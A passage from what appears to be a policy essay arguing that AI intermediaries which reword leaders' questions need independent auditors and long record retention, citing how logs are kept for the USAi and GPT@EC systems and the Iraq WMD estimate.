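The auditor should not work for the minister's office or for whoever writes the neutral questions. Existing gateways already allow some outside oversight. GSA's policy lets agencies use the logs for work by inspectors general and by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The European Ombudsman and the Court of Justice can receive data from GPT@EC. But these arrangements are for general oversight, and their privacy rules limit what an auditor of blinding could see. In GPT@EC's audit log, conversations are encrypted so that nobody, including system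 administrators, can read them. An auditor would learn that a question was sent but not how its wording had changed.

Limits on how long records are kept cause a similar difficulty. USAi keeps raw conversations for 30 days, and GPT@EC keeps its audit logs for a year. The Senate committee's report on the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons came out in 2004, and either system would have deleted the evidence by then unless someone had saved it as an official record. An intermediary that advises leaders would have to keep its records for years, under the control of someone outside the leader's office. Those records would then be the most complete account of what the leader had wanted to know.
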